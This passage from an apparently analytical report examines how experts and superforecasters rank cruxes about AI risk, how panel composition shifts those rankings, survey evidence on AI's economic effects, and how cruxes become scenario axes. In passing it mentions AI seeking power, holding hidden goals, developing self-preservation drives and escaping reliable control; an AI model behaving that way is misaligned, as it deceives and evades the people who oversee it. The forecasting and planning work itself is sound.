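| Rival countries or companies spend heavily on AI and none dominates | 2030 | 0.26% | 0.37% |
| A machine outscores graduate students in a general exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Companies let AI do much of their buying | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The groups disagreed most about "no aligned AGI". The experts gave it a 46 per cent chance on average, and would raise their extinction forecasts by about half if it happened. The superforecasters gave it 34 per cent, but would lower their forecasts by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would most likely have no AGI at all, which would mean the two groups interpreted the question differently.

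The experts' 14.71 per cent is also higher than their average answers would give. Under the earlier formulas, an expert who started at 17 per cent, gave the event a 46 per cent chance and would raise the forecast by half if it happened would score the question at about 5 per cent of the maximum. Some of the six experts who rated it must therefore have scored it far higher.

The groups' positions were reversed on the pathogen question. If experts judged such pathogens feasible, the superforecasters' extinction forecasts would nearly double, while the concerned experts' would fall slightly. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration also cared about lethal technology, while the median concerned participant did not, but many of the same people answered in both studies.

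The groups did agree on some questions. Both ranked administrative disempowerment first among the 2030 questions, though in each group one person's strong opinion contributed to that ranking. The questions about power-seeking AI and about high investment with little attention to safety were in the top half of both lists. Neither group expected to learn much from an AI passing for human or from a decline in public institutions.

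The experts found later questions more informative. Those due after 2030 averaged 5.9 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.63 per cent for those due by 2030. The difference was one of the few statistically significant results (p = 0.043), and it held when any single question or respondent was removed. The superforecasters' averages, for the interview questions alone, were much closer, at 1.5 and 1.2 per cent. So if planners ask concerned experts only for cruxes that will resolve within a few years, they will probably miss the ones that matter most to those experts.

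The order of individual questions is much less certain. Among the experts' later questions, "no aligned AGI" scored almost 60 times as high as the question about failing institutions, but even this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.638). With so few raters and such varied answers, a different group of concerned experts could have ranked the questions differently.

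### How many experts it takes to change the top crux

Suppose planners put both groups on one panel and rank the thirteen questions by their mean scores. If a share s of the raters are concerned experts and the rest are skeptical superforecasters, the two leading questions score:

Administrative disempowerment: 3.55(1 − s) + 1.26s

No aligned AGI: 0.37(1 − s) + 14.71s

The scores are equal when s = 3.18 ÷ 16.63, or about 19 per cent. The panel's top crux is administrative disempowerment when s is below this value and "no aligned AGI" when s is above it. The table applies this to a panel of twenty.

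| Concerned experts out of 20 | Administrative disempowerment | No aligned AGI | High investment, little attention to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **3.55%** | 0.37% | 0.54% |
| 3 | **3.21%** | 2.52% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 3.09% | **3.24%** | 2.47% |
| 10 | 2.41% | **7.54%** | 5.37% |
| 20 | 1.26% | **14.71%** | 10.19% |

Replacing one superforecaster with an expert, which raises the number of experts on the panel from three to four, changes the top crux even though nobody has changed their mind. The planners would then watch for progress on alignment up to 2070 instead of for AI systems cutting people off from their bank accounts by 2030. Administrative disempowerment drops to third once experts make up just over a quarter of the panel, and to fifth at about 54 per cent.

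Such a small minority can decide the result because the experts' scores are much higher. Their top question scores 14.71 per cent of maximum VOI among the experts, while the superforecasters' top question scores only 3.55 per cent among the superforecasters. Even with this percentage measure, people who expect to learn a lot can still outweigh people who expect to learn little.

The 19 per cent figure is rough because it depends on a few individuals. If the superforecaster who gave administrative disempowerment its very high score had not taken part, and the other averages had stayed the same, the question about deep learning revenue would have led the superforecasters' list, and experts would have needed only about 9 per cent of the places to change the top crux. If the experts had scored "no aligned AGI" half as high, they would have needed 34 per cent.

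If the average used standardised scores instead, "no aligned AGI" would never rank first, whatever the mix of panellists. The question about a power-seeking AI would rank first until experts made up about 55 per cent of the panel, and administrative disempowerment would rank first above that share. Planners who publish a single ranking from a mixed panel should therefore say how many people of each kind were on it and how they averaged the scores.

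The calculation also doesn't show the effect of adding experts in general to a panel. All the experts who rated these questions were worried about AI, while none of the superforecasters were. The groups also differed in professional training and forecasting experience, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell which of these differences explained the ratings. A machine learning professor who put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent might rate the questions much as the superforecasters did, and adding four such professors to a panel might leave administrative disempowerment ranked first.

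### Stand-ins for the experts

Experts were happy to be interviewed but less keen to rate questions, which is slow work, so McCaslin and colleagues had five stand-ins answer for them in the first round of filtering.

For the 2030 questions, these stand-ins' ratings had a strong negative correlation with those of the real experts, which is worse than guessing. The experts ranked the stand-ins' first choice, the question about deep learning revenue, fourth of seven, and their second choice, about rivals spending heavily on AI, fifth. The experts' own second choice was the question about companies letting AI do their buying, which the superforecasters ranked last. The researchers had drawn that question at random from those that both the stand-ins and the superforecasters had placed in the lower half.

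Only four experts rated that question, and it was a single random draw from the rejected questions, so its second place may have been luck. But if it could rank that high, other rejected questions might have done well too. The researchers think that many of the 2030 questions they eliminated might have scored better with these experts than the average question they kept, but this can't be checked because no expert rated the eliminated questions.

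The stand-ins matched the experts better on later questions, where the correlation between their ratings was between 0.4 and 0.5 in the right direction. The experts ranked the stand-ins' first choice, about AI doing executives' jobs, only fifth of six, but ranked their second choice, about high investment and little attention to safety, second. The experts' favourite, "No aligned AGI", reached the final survey because it had the highest value of discrimination between the superforecasters and the stand-ins among the later questions. If the researchers had filtered only by what the superforecasters found informative, the experts might never have seen it.

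The superforecasters' snap judgments did not predict their own considered ratings of the 2030 questions. For the later questions, by contrast, the correlation between the two rounds was 0.99 overall, and five of the eight superforecasters were very consistent individually. People's ratings of near-term cruxes therefore seem likely to be unstable, which would make them hard for a colleague to predict. This instability, rather than poor knowledge of the experts, may have been the stand-ins' main problem. More thinking time would probably make ratings more stable, whether the raters are experts or stand-ins. But stand-ins who think for longer can still be wrong about the experts, and the only way to find out is to ask some of the experts too.

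## Whether profession or prior belief separates the groups

The concerned experts and the superforecasters did different kinds of work, and they already held different opinions about AI when the studies began. To find out which difference matters more, researchers need to recruit people from several professions without regard to their opinions. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, comes close to doing this, and its results are evidence against a large effect of profession.

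### LEAP's 408 comparisons

LEAP's organisers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, pairing each profession with every other. They used the 68 forecasts from the first three surveys in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the four professions do not differ systematically.

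If the professions held the same views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would still look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about one time in a hundred. But they are far from independent, because the same people answered many questions, and an economist who expects slow progress on driverless cars probably expects it in drug discovery too. Each profession also appears in three of the six pairs, so a few unusual economists can affect half of the comparisons. If the 408 tests contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, chance would produce a result like this about one time in eight.

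Tests can also miss real differences. With 68 economists and 76 computer scientists, a simple comparison of averages has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, but only a 22 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2. A single non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the groups do not differ.

The whole set of 408 comparisons is more informative. If every pair of professions differed by 0.2 standard deviations on every question, one would expect at least 90 significant results. The actual rate is about what one would expect if every true difference were 0.08 standard deviations, or if 14 comparisons had true differences of half a standard deviation and the other 394 had none. Widespread large differences are therefore unlikely, but there could be a few on particular subjects, and those might matter a lot to someone looking for cruxes.

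Individual experts disagree widely. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered with AI to make up at least half of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10 per cent. On questions that let experts express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 per cent of the total variation to disagreement between people and 49 per cent to each person's uncertainty. Profession can explain little of that disagreement. Even if two equally large professions differed by half a standard deviation, profession would account for only about 6 per cent of the variance in forecasts.

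### Five groups and three scenarios

Karger and colleagues found much the same in their study of AI's economic effects, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. In most of the analysis, they combined the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

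The study's three scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably at the end of 2030, but don't specify how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of the jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days.

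On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, AI experts 16, superforecasters 13 and the public 18. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth, averaged over the five years ending on each date.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 0.1 points |
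| Growth to 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.4 points |
| Growth to 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.5 points |
| Growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.8 points |

The groups' forecasts differ more when they are for later dates and assume more capable AI. Even in the last row, though, AI experts differ more from one another than from economists. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts runs from 3.1 to 10 per cent.

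The economists' forecasts also depended on which economists took part. Participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers. Under rapid progress, this lowered the economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 (the share of adults working or looking for work) from 58 to 55 per cent. The AI experts' median was 54, so most of the apparent gap between the two professions came from the mix of economists.

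Groups with similar forecasts had different opinions about policy. Only 14 per cent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 35 per cent of AI experts and 57 per cent of the public. Comparing only growth forecasts would miss this difference.

### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

Two people can disagree about future economic growth because one expects AI to improve faster, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. Tom Cunningham, who reviewed growth forecasts in 2025, argued that the disagreement is mostly about AI's progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts into parts, and reached the opposite conclusion.

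Three imaginary forecasters show how the method works. All of them expect 2 per cent growth unless AI progress is rapid.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 4% | 2.4% |
| B | 40% | 4% | 2.8% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 3.2% |

A and B disagree only about pace, while A and C disagree only about effects. To combine all three views, we can choose one person at random and use that person's probabilities to decide whether progress is rapid. Progress is then rapid 26.7 per cent of the time. Half of those cases come from B, who considers rapid progress twice as likely as the others do, so average growth in those cases is 5 per cent.

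A and B are each 1 point below that average and C is 3 points above it, so the variance is 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3. Multiplying this by the 26.7 per cent chance of rapid progress gives 0.8, the variance due to disagreement about effects. They all expect the same growth without rapid progress, so that case adds no variance.

For pace, the average growth rates with and without rapid progress differ by 3 points. The three forecasters' probabilities of rapid progress (0.2, 0.4 and 0.2) have a variance of 0.0089, which gives 0.08 when multiplied by 3². Each forecaster is also unsure whether progress will be rapid. The average of p(1 − p) over the three is 0.187, which contributes 1.68 when multiplied by 3². If each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within either scenario has a standard deviation of 2 points, that adds another 4.

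| Source of variance | Three forecasters | Share of their total | Share in economists' forecasts to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 4.00 | 61% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.80 | 12% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about whether progress is rapid | 1.68 | 26% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about whether progress is rapid | 0.08 | 1% | 0.3% |

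Among real economists, disagreement about economic growth within a given AI scenario was about fifty times as large as disagreement about whether AI progress will be rapid. The slow spread of new technology may help explain this. In their written responses, it was the reason economists gave most often for why advanced AI might add only modestly to growth, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples.

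Pace can still be a crux for an individual economist. In the last column, uncertainty about pace makes up 4.9 of the 83.6 points of economists' own uncertainty, so learning whether progress was rapid would remove roughly 6 per cent of it. The figures for the other groups are 6 to 8 per cent, so a question can be informative for nearly everyone and still explain almost none of their disagreement.

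The fiftyfold ratio may overstate how much more the economists disagreed about the effects of very capable AI than about the pace of AI progress. About two thirds of their disagreement within scenarios came from the slow and moderate ones, where they may have been disagreeing about trade wars or an ageing population. But the rapid scenario alone contributed 5.6 per cent of the total variance, still far more than the 0.3 per cent from disagreement about pace.

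Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they had not asked for full ranges of uncertainty in each. Economists disagreed widely about the chance of slow progress, with the middle half of their answers running from 17 to 60 per cent. The method counts the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about the effects of AI progress rather than its pace. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart, so by a rough calculation, correcting for this would move only one or two percentage points of the total variance from effects to pace.

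The last problem is that the method measures how much people would disagree if they knew the scenario, which is not quite the same as why their overall forecasts differ. C's overall forecast is only 0.8 points above A's because C, like A, considers rapid progress unlikely. If A, B and C all gave rapid progress the same 26.7 per cent chance, the variance of their overall forecasts would be 0.25. If they all expected 5 per cent growth under rapid progress, the variance would be 0.08. By this measure, disagreement about effects matters about three times as much as disagreement about pace, while the study's method gives a ratio of ten.

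### The same test within each group

Karger and colleagues' finding holds within each group they analysed: economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. For every economic outcome and both dates, disagreement within scenarios was at least about twenty times as large as disagreement about whether progress would be rapid. AI company employees may still be an exception, because the analysis merged industry and policy. The researchers also dropped forecasts that their model could not make consistent, including 22 per cent of the AI experts' growth forecasts for 2030 and 38 per cent of the public's.

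A simpler check uses people's overall forecasts instead of the decomposition. Karger and colleagues divided each group by how likely its members thought rapid progress was, and separately by whether they expected growth of at least 5 per cent a year by 2030 if progress was rapid. The table shows each subgroup's median forecast for labour force participation in 2050, with no scenario assumed.

| Group | Rapid progress less likely | Rapid progress more likely | Growth under 5% if rapid | Growth of 5% or more if rapid |
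|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| AI experts | 59.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Superforecasters | 58.0% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 50.0% |
| Public | 60.8% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Beliefs about pace make a difference of at most 2 points to forecasts of how many people will be working in 2050. Beliefs about what very capable AI would do to growth make a difference of 6.7 points among economists and 10.5 among superforecasters, but none among the public. The median forecasts of economists, AI experts and superforecasters are all within 2 points of one another. Knowing what an economist or superforecaster believes about AI's effect on growth would therefore help more in predicting their forecast than knowing which group they belong to.

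The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The 5 per cent threshold separates a fairly extreme minority from the rest, whereas the division by pace splits each group roughly in half. The high-growth camps are small, with 15 economists, 16 AI experts and 10 superforecasters. Beliefs about growth are naturally related to beliefs about jobs, so the split partly measures how consistent each person's views are. That helps to explain why prior belief predicts answers so well, but not where the belief came from. Professional training could be one source, although if it were the main one, the professions should differ more than they do.

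### Where professions differ in LEAP

Karger's sample had no separate group of computer scientists. LEAP gave its members a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026, and the results offer less support for the view that profession doesn't matter.

| Median forecast | Economists | Industry and policy | Computer scientists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 20% | 23% | 15% | 15% |
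| Growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth to 2030 if progress is slow | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | 55.0% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 55.8% |

The overall growth forecasts of economists and computer scientists differ by only half a point. But the economists' median forecast is 0.7 points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, while the computer scientists' is 2.5 points higher. The pace of AI progress therefore seems to be a much stronger crux for computer scientists' growth forecasts. Computer scientists also considered rapid progress less likely than economists did, which lowers their overall forecast and hides some of the difference between the groups.

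The sample included only 54 economists and 51 computer scientists, and their answers overlapped. For growth under rapid progress, the middle half of forecasts ran from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent among economists and from 3.5 to 9.3 per cent among computer scientists. A rough calculation from these ranges suggests that chance alone would seldom produce the 2-percentage-point gap between the medians. But this gap is one of the widest among many comparisons, so the true difference is probably smaller.

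Later waves mostly compare experts as a whole with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, run in April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 per cent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Asked when this would happen if it did, experts said 2050 and superforecasters said 2047. The survey also repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040, answered on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups in nine months.

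### Forecasts of catastrophe in wave 9

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered AI-related catastrophe, the subject on which earlier studies had found the widest gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' forecasts of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median forecast was 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

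The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts, with no scenario assumed, gave 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave 5 per cent by 2050 and superforecasters gave 0.73 per cent, so LEAP's experts are about halfway between them in ratio terms. One would expect this if the tournament attracted unusually worried experts and LEAP's recruitment by profession did not. But four years had passed, the questions differed slightly, and LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as technical experts. LEAP's 2030 figure is also almost the same as the tournament experts' 0.35 per cent, so recruitment can hardly be the whole explanation.

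These results pool the four professions, so they cannot show whether economists and computer scientists disagree about catastrophe. That is worth knowing because the pace of progress matters a great deal here. An expert might share the medians for 2100 and give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. By the formulas used earlier, learning whether progress was rapid would then be worth roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the maximum, depending on how dangerous the expert considers moderate progress.

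Superforecasters were more worried than experts about smaller disasters, so they don't simply give lower probabilities to every harm from AI. They gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent among experts and 35 per cent among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

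Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and others doubted it. This crux appears in their written reasons but not in the median forecasts.

### Machine learning academics and safety researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how easily profession and belief can be confused. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10 per cent responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

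Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63 per cent of all respondents and 70 per cent of the academics had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

Field also asked for agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. These five are the most relevant.

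| Statement, in brief | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

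Academics and industry staff have different employers and incentives, yet their averages in this table never differ by more than 0.3 points. Safety researchers differ from academics by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Many safety researchers were probably worried before they took the job, so this gap could come from their work, their prior beliefs, or both. Their averages all match multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the sample included only seven of them.

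Field describes two clusters of opinion. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off, and that others exaggerate the risks. Experts in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters cut across professions, since academics and industry staff on average sit near the middle of the scale.

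Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. Some evidence supports this. Only 15 per cent of those who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But worried people are also more likely to read about safety, and the few safety researchers in the sample probably strengthen the pattern. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks, so familiarity would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Reading about AI risk barely changed anyone's opinion, though one short passage is a weak test.

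Unfamiliar vocabulary could still affect a search for cruxes. An academic who has never heard of instrumental convergence is unlikely to propose it by name. But many respondents held a version of the idea without knowing the term, since 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation. An interviewer who uses ordinary words will probably find more such cruxes than one who uses one camp's jargon.

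The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76 per cent considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. The result fits the low agreement among Field's academics that existing methods can produce AGI, but it doesn't mean that most researchers expect AGI to be far off. Someone can think that scaling needs one more good idea and expect that idea next year. Whether scaling suffices is then a weak crux for when AGI will arrive, though it could be decisive for someone who expects no new ideas for decades. The survey didn't measure how much respondents' other views depended on their view of scaling.

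### Why other studies found wider gaps

Recruitment by belief explains much of the gap in the adversarial collaboration and in the conditional trees study, which shared many of its participants. The organisers of the collaboration chose people for their opposing forecasts, so the two camps would have been far apart even if everyone had had the same job. Recruitment explains less of the gap in the 2022 tournament. Its organisers did not select for opinion, and its AI experts were no more worried than the machine learning authors in the AI Impacts survey.

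Recruitment also cannot explain why the two camps in the adversarial collaboration agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100 but disagreed about catastrophe. The outcome being forecast must therefore matter too. A forecast of extinction depends on many successive judgments, few of which anyone has been able to check against experience. If one person gives each of four necessary steps a 50 per cent chance and another gives each 70 per cent, they will end up at about 6 and 24 per cent. Economic forecasts are easier to anchor because everyone can look at past growth rates. Karger and colleagues displayed those rates prominently in their survey and suggest that participants may have relied on them too heavily.

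The choice of scale also makes extinction forecasts look further apart. The eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament was only 2.6 percentage points. People usually describe gaps in growth forecasts in points, which makes them sound small.

But long chains of judgment and awkward scales would also make people within a profession disagree, so they don't explain why superforecasters in 2022 were mostly on one side and AI experts on the other. Some of that split may come from superforecasters' habit of expecting little change, and some from who applied. The available results don't show how much each contributed.

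LEAP's 408 comparisons were of forecasts, and people with equal forecasts can have different cruxes. The growth forecasts from February 2026 suggest that this happens between professions, since economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts until they had to assume rapid AI progress. This can't explain the tournament gap, which was itself a gap in forecasts. But it makes LEAP's small differences weak evidence that economists and computer scientists would propose or rank the same cruxes, and the four professions weren't asked to do either in any of these studies. The February survey includes each member's growth forecast under all three scenarios, so LEAP's organisers could calculate how much each person's forecast changes with the pace of AI progress, and test whether that depends more on the person's profession or on what they already believed about AI.

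## How cruxes are turned into scenario axes

Economists and computer scientists can have different cruxes even when their forecasts are similar. Planners benefit from that difference only if it remains after they reduce a long list of cruxes to a few scenario axes. They do this in roughly five steps: grouping similar cruxes, scoring them for importance and uncertainty, dropping correlated ones, choosing the axes, and naming the two ends of each. Panelists can take part in every step, but the planning team often does most of the work.

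### From a list of cruxes to named axes

Planners first group similar questions, because people often word the same concern differently. Suppose twenty panelists have one vote each. Six vote for a question about AI capabilities, five for one about safety, and three each for questions about layoffs, retraining and wages. The capabilities question wins. If the planners had merged the three labour questions before the vote, labour would probably have won with nine votes.

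Groups that are too broad cause a different problem. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the British government's foresight team developed in 2023, grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five. One of the five was how much people use AI. Its high end combined widespread use with positive public sentiment, so a future in which everyone uses AI and most people resent it fits neither end.

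The second step is to score each group for importance and uncertainty. Something important but nearly certain makes a poor axis because it belongs in every scenario. For example, the office assumed in all its scenarios that the leading AI models would improve further, and used the extent of that improvement as an axis.

An average can hide whether panelists disagree or are each unsure. If ten panelists give an event a 95 per cent chance and ten give it 5 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if all twenty had said 50 per cent. Either case could justify an axis, since the planners don't know which half of the divided panel is right. Schmalz and colleagues also found that statements which divide a panel can be valuable. If panelists have already estimated the value of information, though, multiplying that estimate by a separate uncertainty score would count uncertainty twice.

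Next, the planners look for cruxes that are correlated. Suppose a panel gives rapid AI progress a 40 per cent chance, and gives unsupervised AI agents a 90 per cent chance if progress is rapid and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Rapid progress with such agents then has a 36 per cent chance, and slower progress without them has a 54 per cent chance. The other two combinations have a total chance of only 10 per cent, so a grid built on these two cruxes would contain two scenarios that the panel considers very unlikely. The planners would do better to keep one crux and pair it with something less closely related.

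Those conditional probabilities are also opinions, and a different panel might give different ones. Machine learning researchers might assume that firms will quickly use any AI that works. Economists who study how slowly technologies spread might think it quite likely that AI will be capable but little used, and would then keep capability and use as separate axes.

Even when a scenario set keeps both axes, its scenarios may not vary them independently. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a 2023 set, has axes for capability and adoption, but in its scenarios the office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption. The 2023 set included such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

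The fourth step is to choose how many axes to keep, and which ones. If each axis has two ends, two axes give four combinations, five give 32 and nine give 512. Planners can write up all four combinations of two axes, but with five or more axes they have to select combinations too, which gives them or their panel another chance to leave something out.

Finally, the planners define the ends of each axis, which must be far enough apart to produce different scenarios but both plausible by the chosen date. In the 2023 British set, the high end of the capability axis was an early form of artificial general intelligence that could improve itself and set its own goals. In the 2026 set, even the low end describes systems that automate many digital tasks, and the office warns that a score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than today's. Two exercises can therefore both have a "capability"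 axis but cover different ranges of futures.

A panel's written reasons can help planners name the ends of an axis. In an example from Finland, *Delphi expert panels in the scenario-based strategic planning of agriculture* (Rikkonen, Kaivo-oja and Aakkula, 2006) presents alternative outcomes for the share of genetically modified varieties in commercial farming, together with the arguments around them. Planners who keep the arguments know why someone considered each end possible, which is useful when most of the panel doubts one end.

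### How one panelist can replace an axis

Small differences between panels matter most at the cut-off for keeping an axis. Suppose twenty panelists rate possible axes from 1 to 5, and the axes ranked second and third have means of 3.90 and 3.85. If one panelist raised the third axis from 3 to 5, its mean would become 3.95 and it would rank second. Planners who keep two axes would then have to replace one of them and rewrite all four scenarios, while planners who keep six would have included both axes anyway.

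The ratings from the conditional trees study would produce even larger changes. As in the earlier calculation, the table pools the mean scores of the study's superforecasters and concerned experts on an imaginary panel of twenty, but it shows the top two cruxes instead of only the first.

| Concerned experts out of 20 | Top crux | Second crux |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years |
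| 1 | AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement | Developers shut down an expensive AI that has sought power |
| 2 or 3 | AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement | No AI system is both highly capable and aligned |
| 4 or 5 | No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement |
| 6 or more | No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | AI investment is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention |

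Replacing six superforecasters with concerned experts, one at a time, produces four different pairs of cruxes, and the last pair includes neither of the original two. The exact points at which the pair changes depend on a few people's answers, but the selection is similarly sensitive to panel membership whenever cruxes have close scores near the cut-off.

The last pair also shows why planners can't simply use the top two cruxes as axes. Both partly concern whether alignment is hard, so they would be correlated. A sensible planner would use only the political attention part of the second crux as the other axis.

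Keeping more axes means fewer cruxes near the cut-off are dropped, but some of the panel's influence then shifts to choosing which combinations become scenarios. The five axes of the 2023 British exercise gave 32 combinations of extreme outcomes. The office removed the least plausible and coherent ones, which left 13, and experts then voted to help select the final five. Different voters could have produced different scenarios from the same axes.

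### Three panels and three grids

Suppose a government planning for 2040 runs the same procedure separately with superforecasters, concerned experts and economists. The three grids below are hypothetical, but their axes are based on the concerns that stood out in the studies described earlier.

The superforecasters might choose one axis about harm that AI has already done and another about access to lethal technology.

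| | Pathogens that could cause extinction are cheap to make | Such pathogens remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has cut millions of people off from banking or voting** | The government has to restore people's access while guarding against an attack | The government restores people's access and restricts the systems responsible |
| **AI has done no harm on this scale** | Laboratories and DNA suppliers come under close supervision | AI policy remains fairly routine |

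Every future fits into some cell, but very different futures can share one. Suppose developers have failed to align very capable systems, which have hidden goals but have not yet hurt anyone. If the pathogens are also out of reach, this future falls in the bottom right cell, along with one in which alignment works perfectly. The grid doesn't distinguish the two, so the government would have no separate plan for finding the hidden goals before the systems caused harm.

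The concerned experts would probably notice that gap, because their axes might be alignment and political attention to safety.

| | Politicians take AI safety seriously | Politicians pay it little attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment methods work** | Regulators require every developer to use them | Careful companies use them and careless ones may not |
| **Alignment methods fail** | Governments restrict the most capable systems | Companies release systems they cannot reliably control |

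But the top left cell could contain a country where safe, well-regulated AI has replaced half of all office workers, or one where those workers still have their jobs and use AI to work shorter hours. An employment ministry would want to prepare very differently for these two futures.

The economists might choose the pace of AI capabilities and their economic effect as their two axes. Economists in the earlier study disagreed much more about the economic effect than about the pace, so a scenario with only one axis might well use the economic effect.

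| | AI greatly changes growth and employment | AI changes them only slightly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI capabilities advance rapidly** | Output rises quickly and many workers need new occupations | Firms have remarkable systems but struggle to use them |
| **AI capabilities advance slowly** | Existing tools spread to almost every firm and raise productivity | The economy looks much as it would have without AI |

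This grid separates the two futures for office workers, but neither axis covers access to lethal technology. A booming economy falls in the top left cell whether a small group could make an extinction-level pathogen or nobody could.

Using all six axes would separate all of these futures but create 64 combinations. The government would have to leave most of them out, and someone would have to judge which ones.

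### Published AI scenario exercises

Several organisations have published AI scenarios in enough detail to compare the people they consulted with the axes they used. The comparison covers two British sets and three others. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, completed *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is about AI and employment.

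| Exercise | People consulted | Who settled the axes | Axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government | The office, using desk research and expert workshops | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; use; geopolitics |
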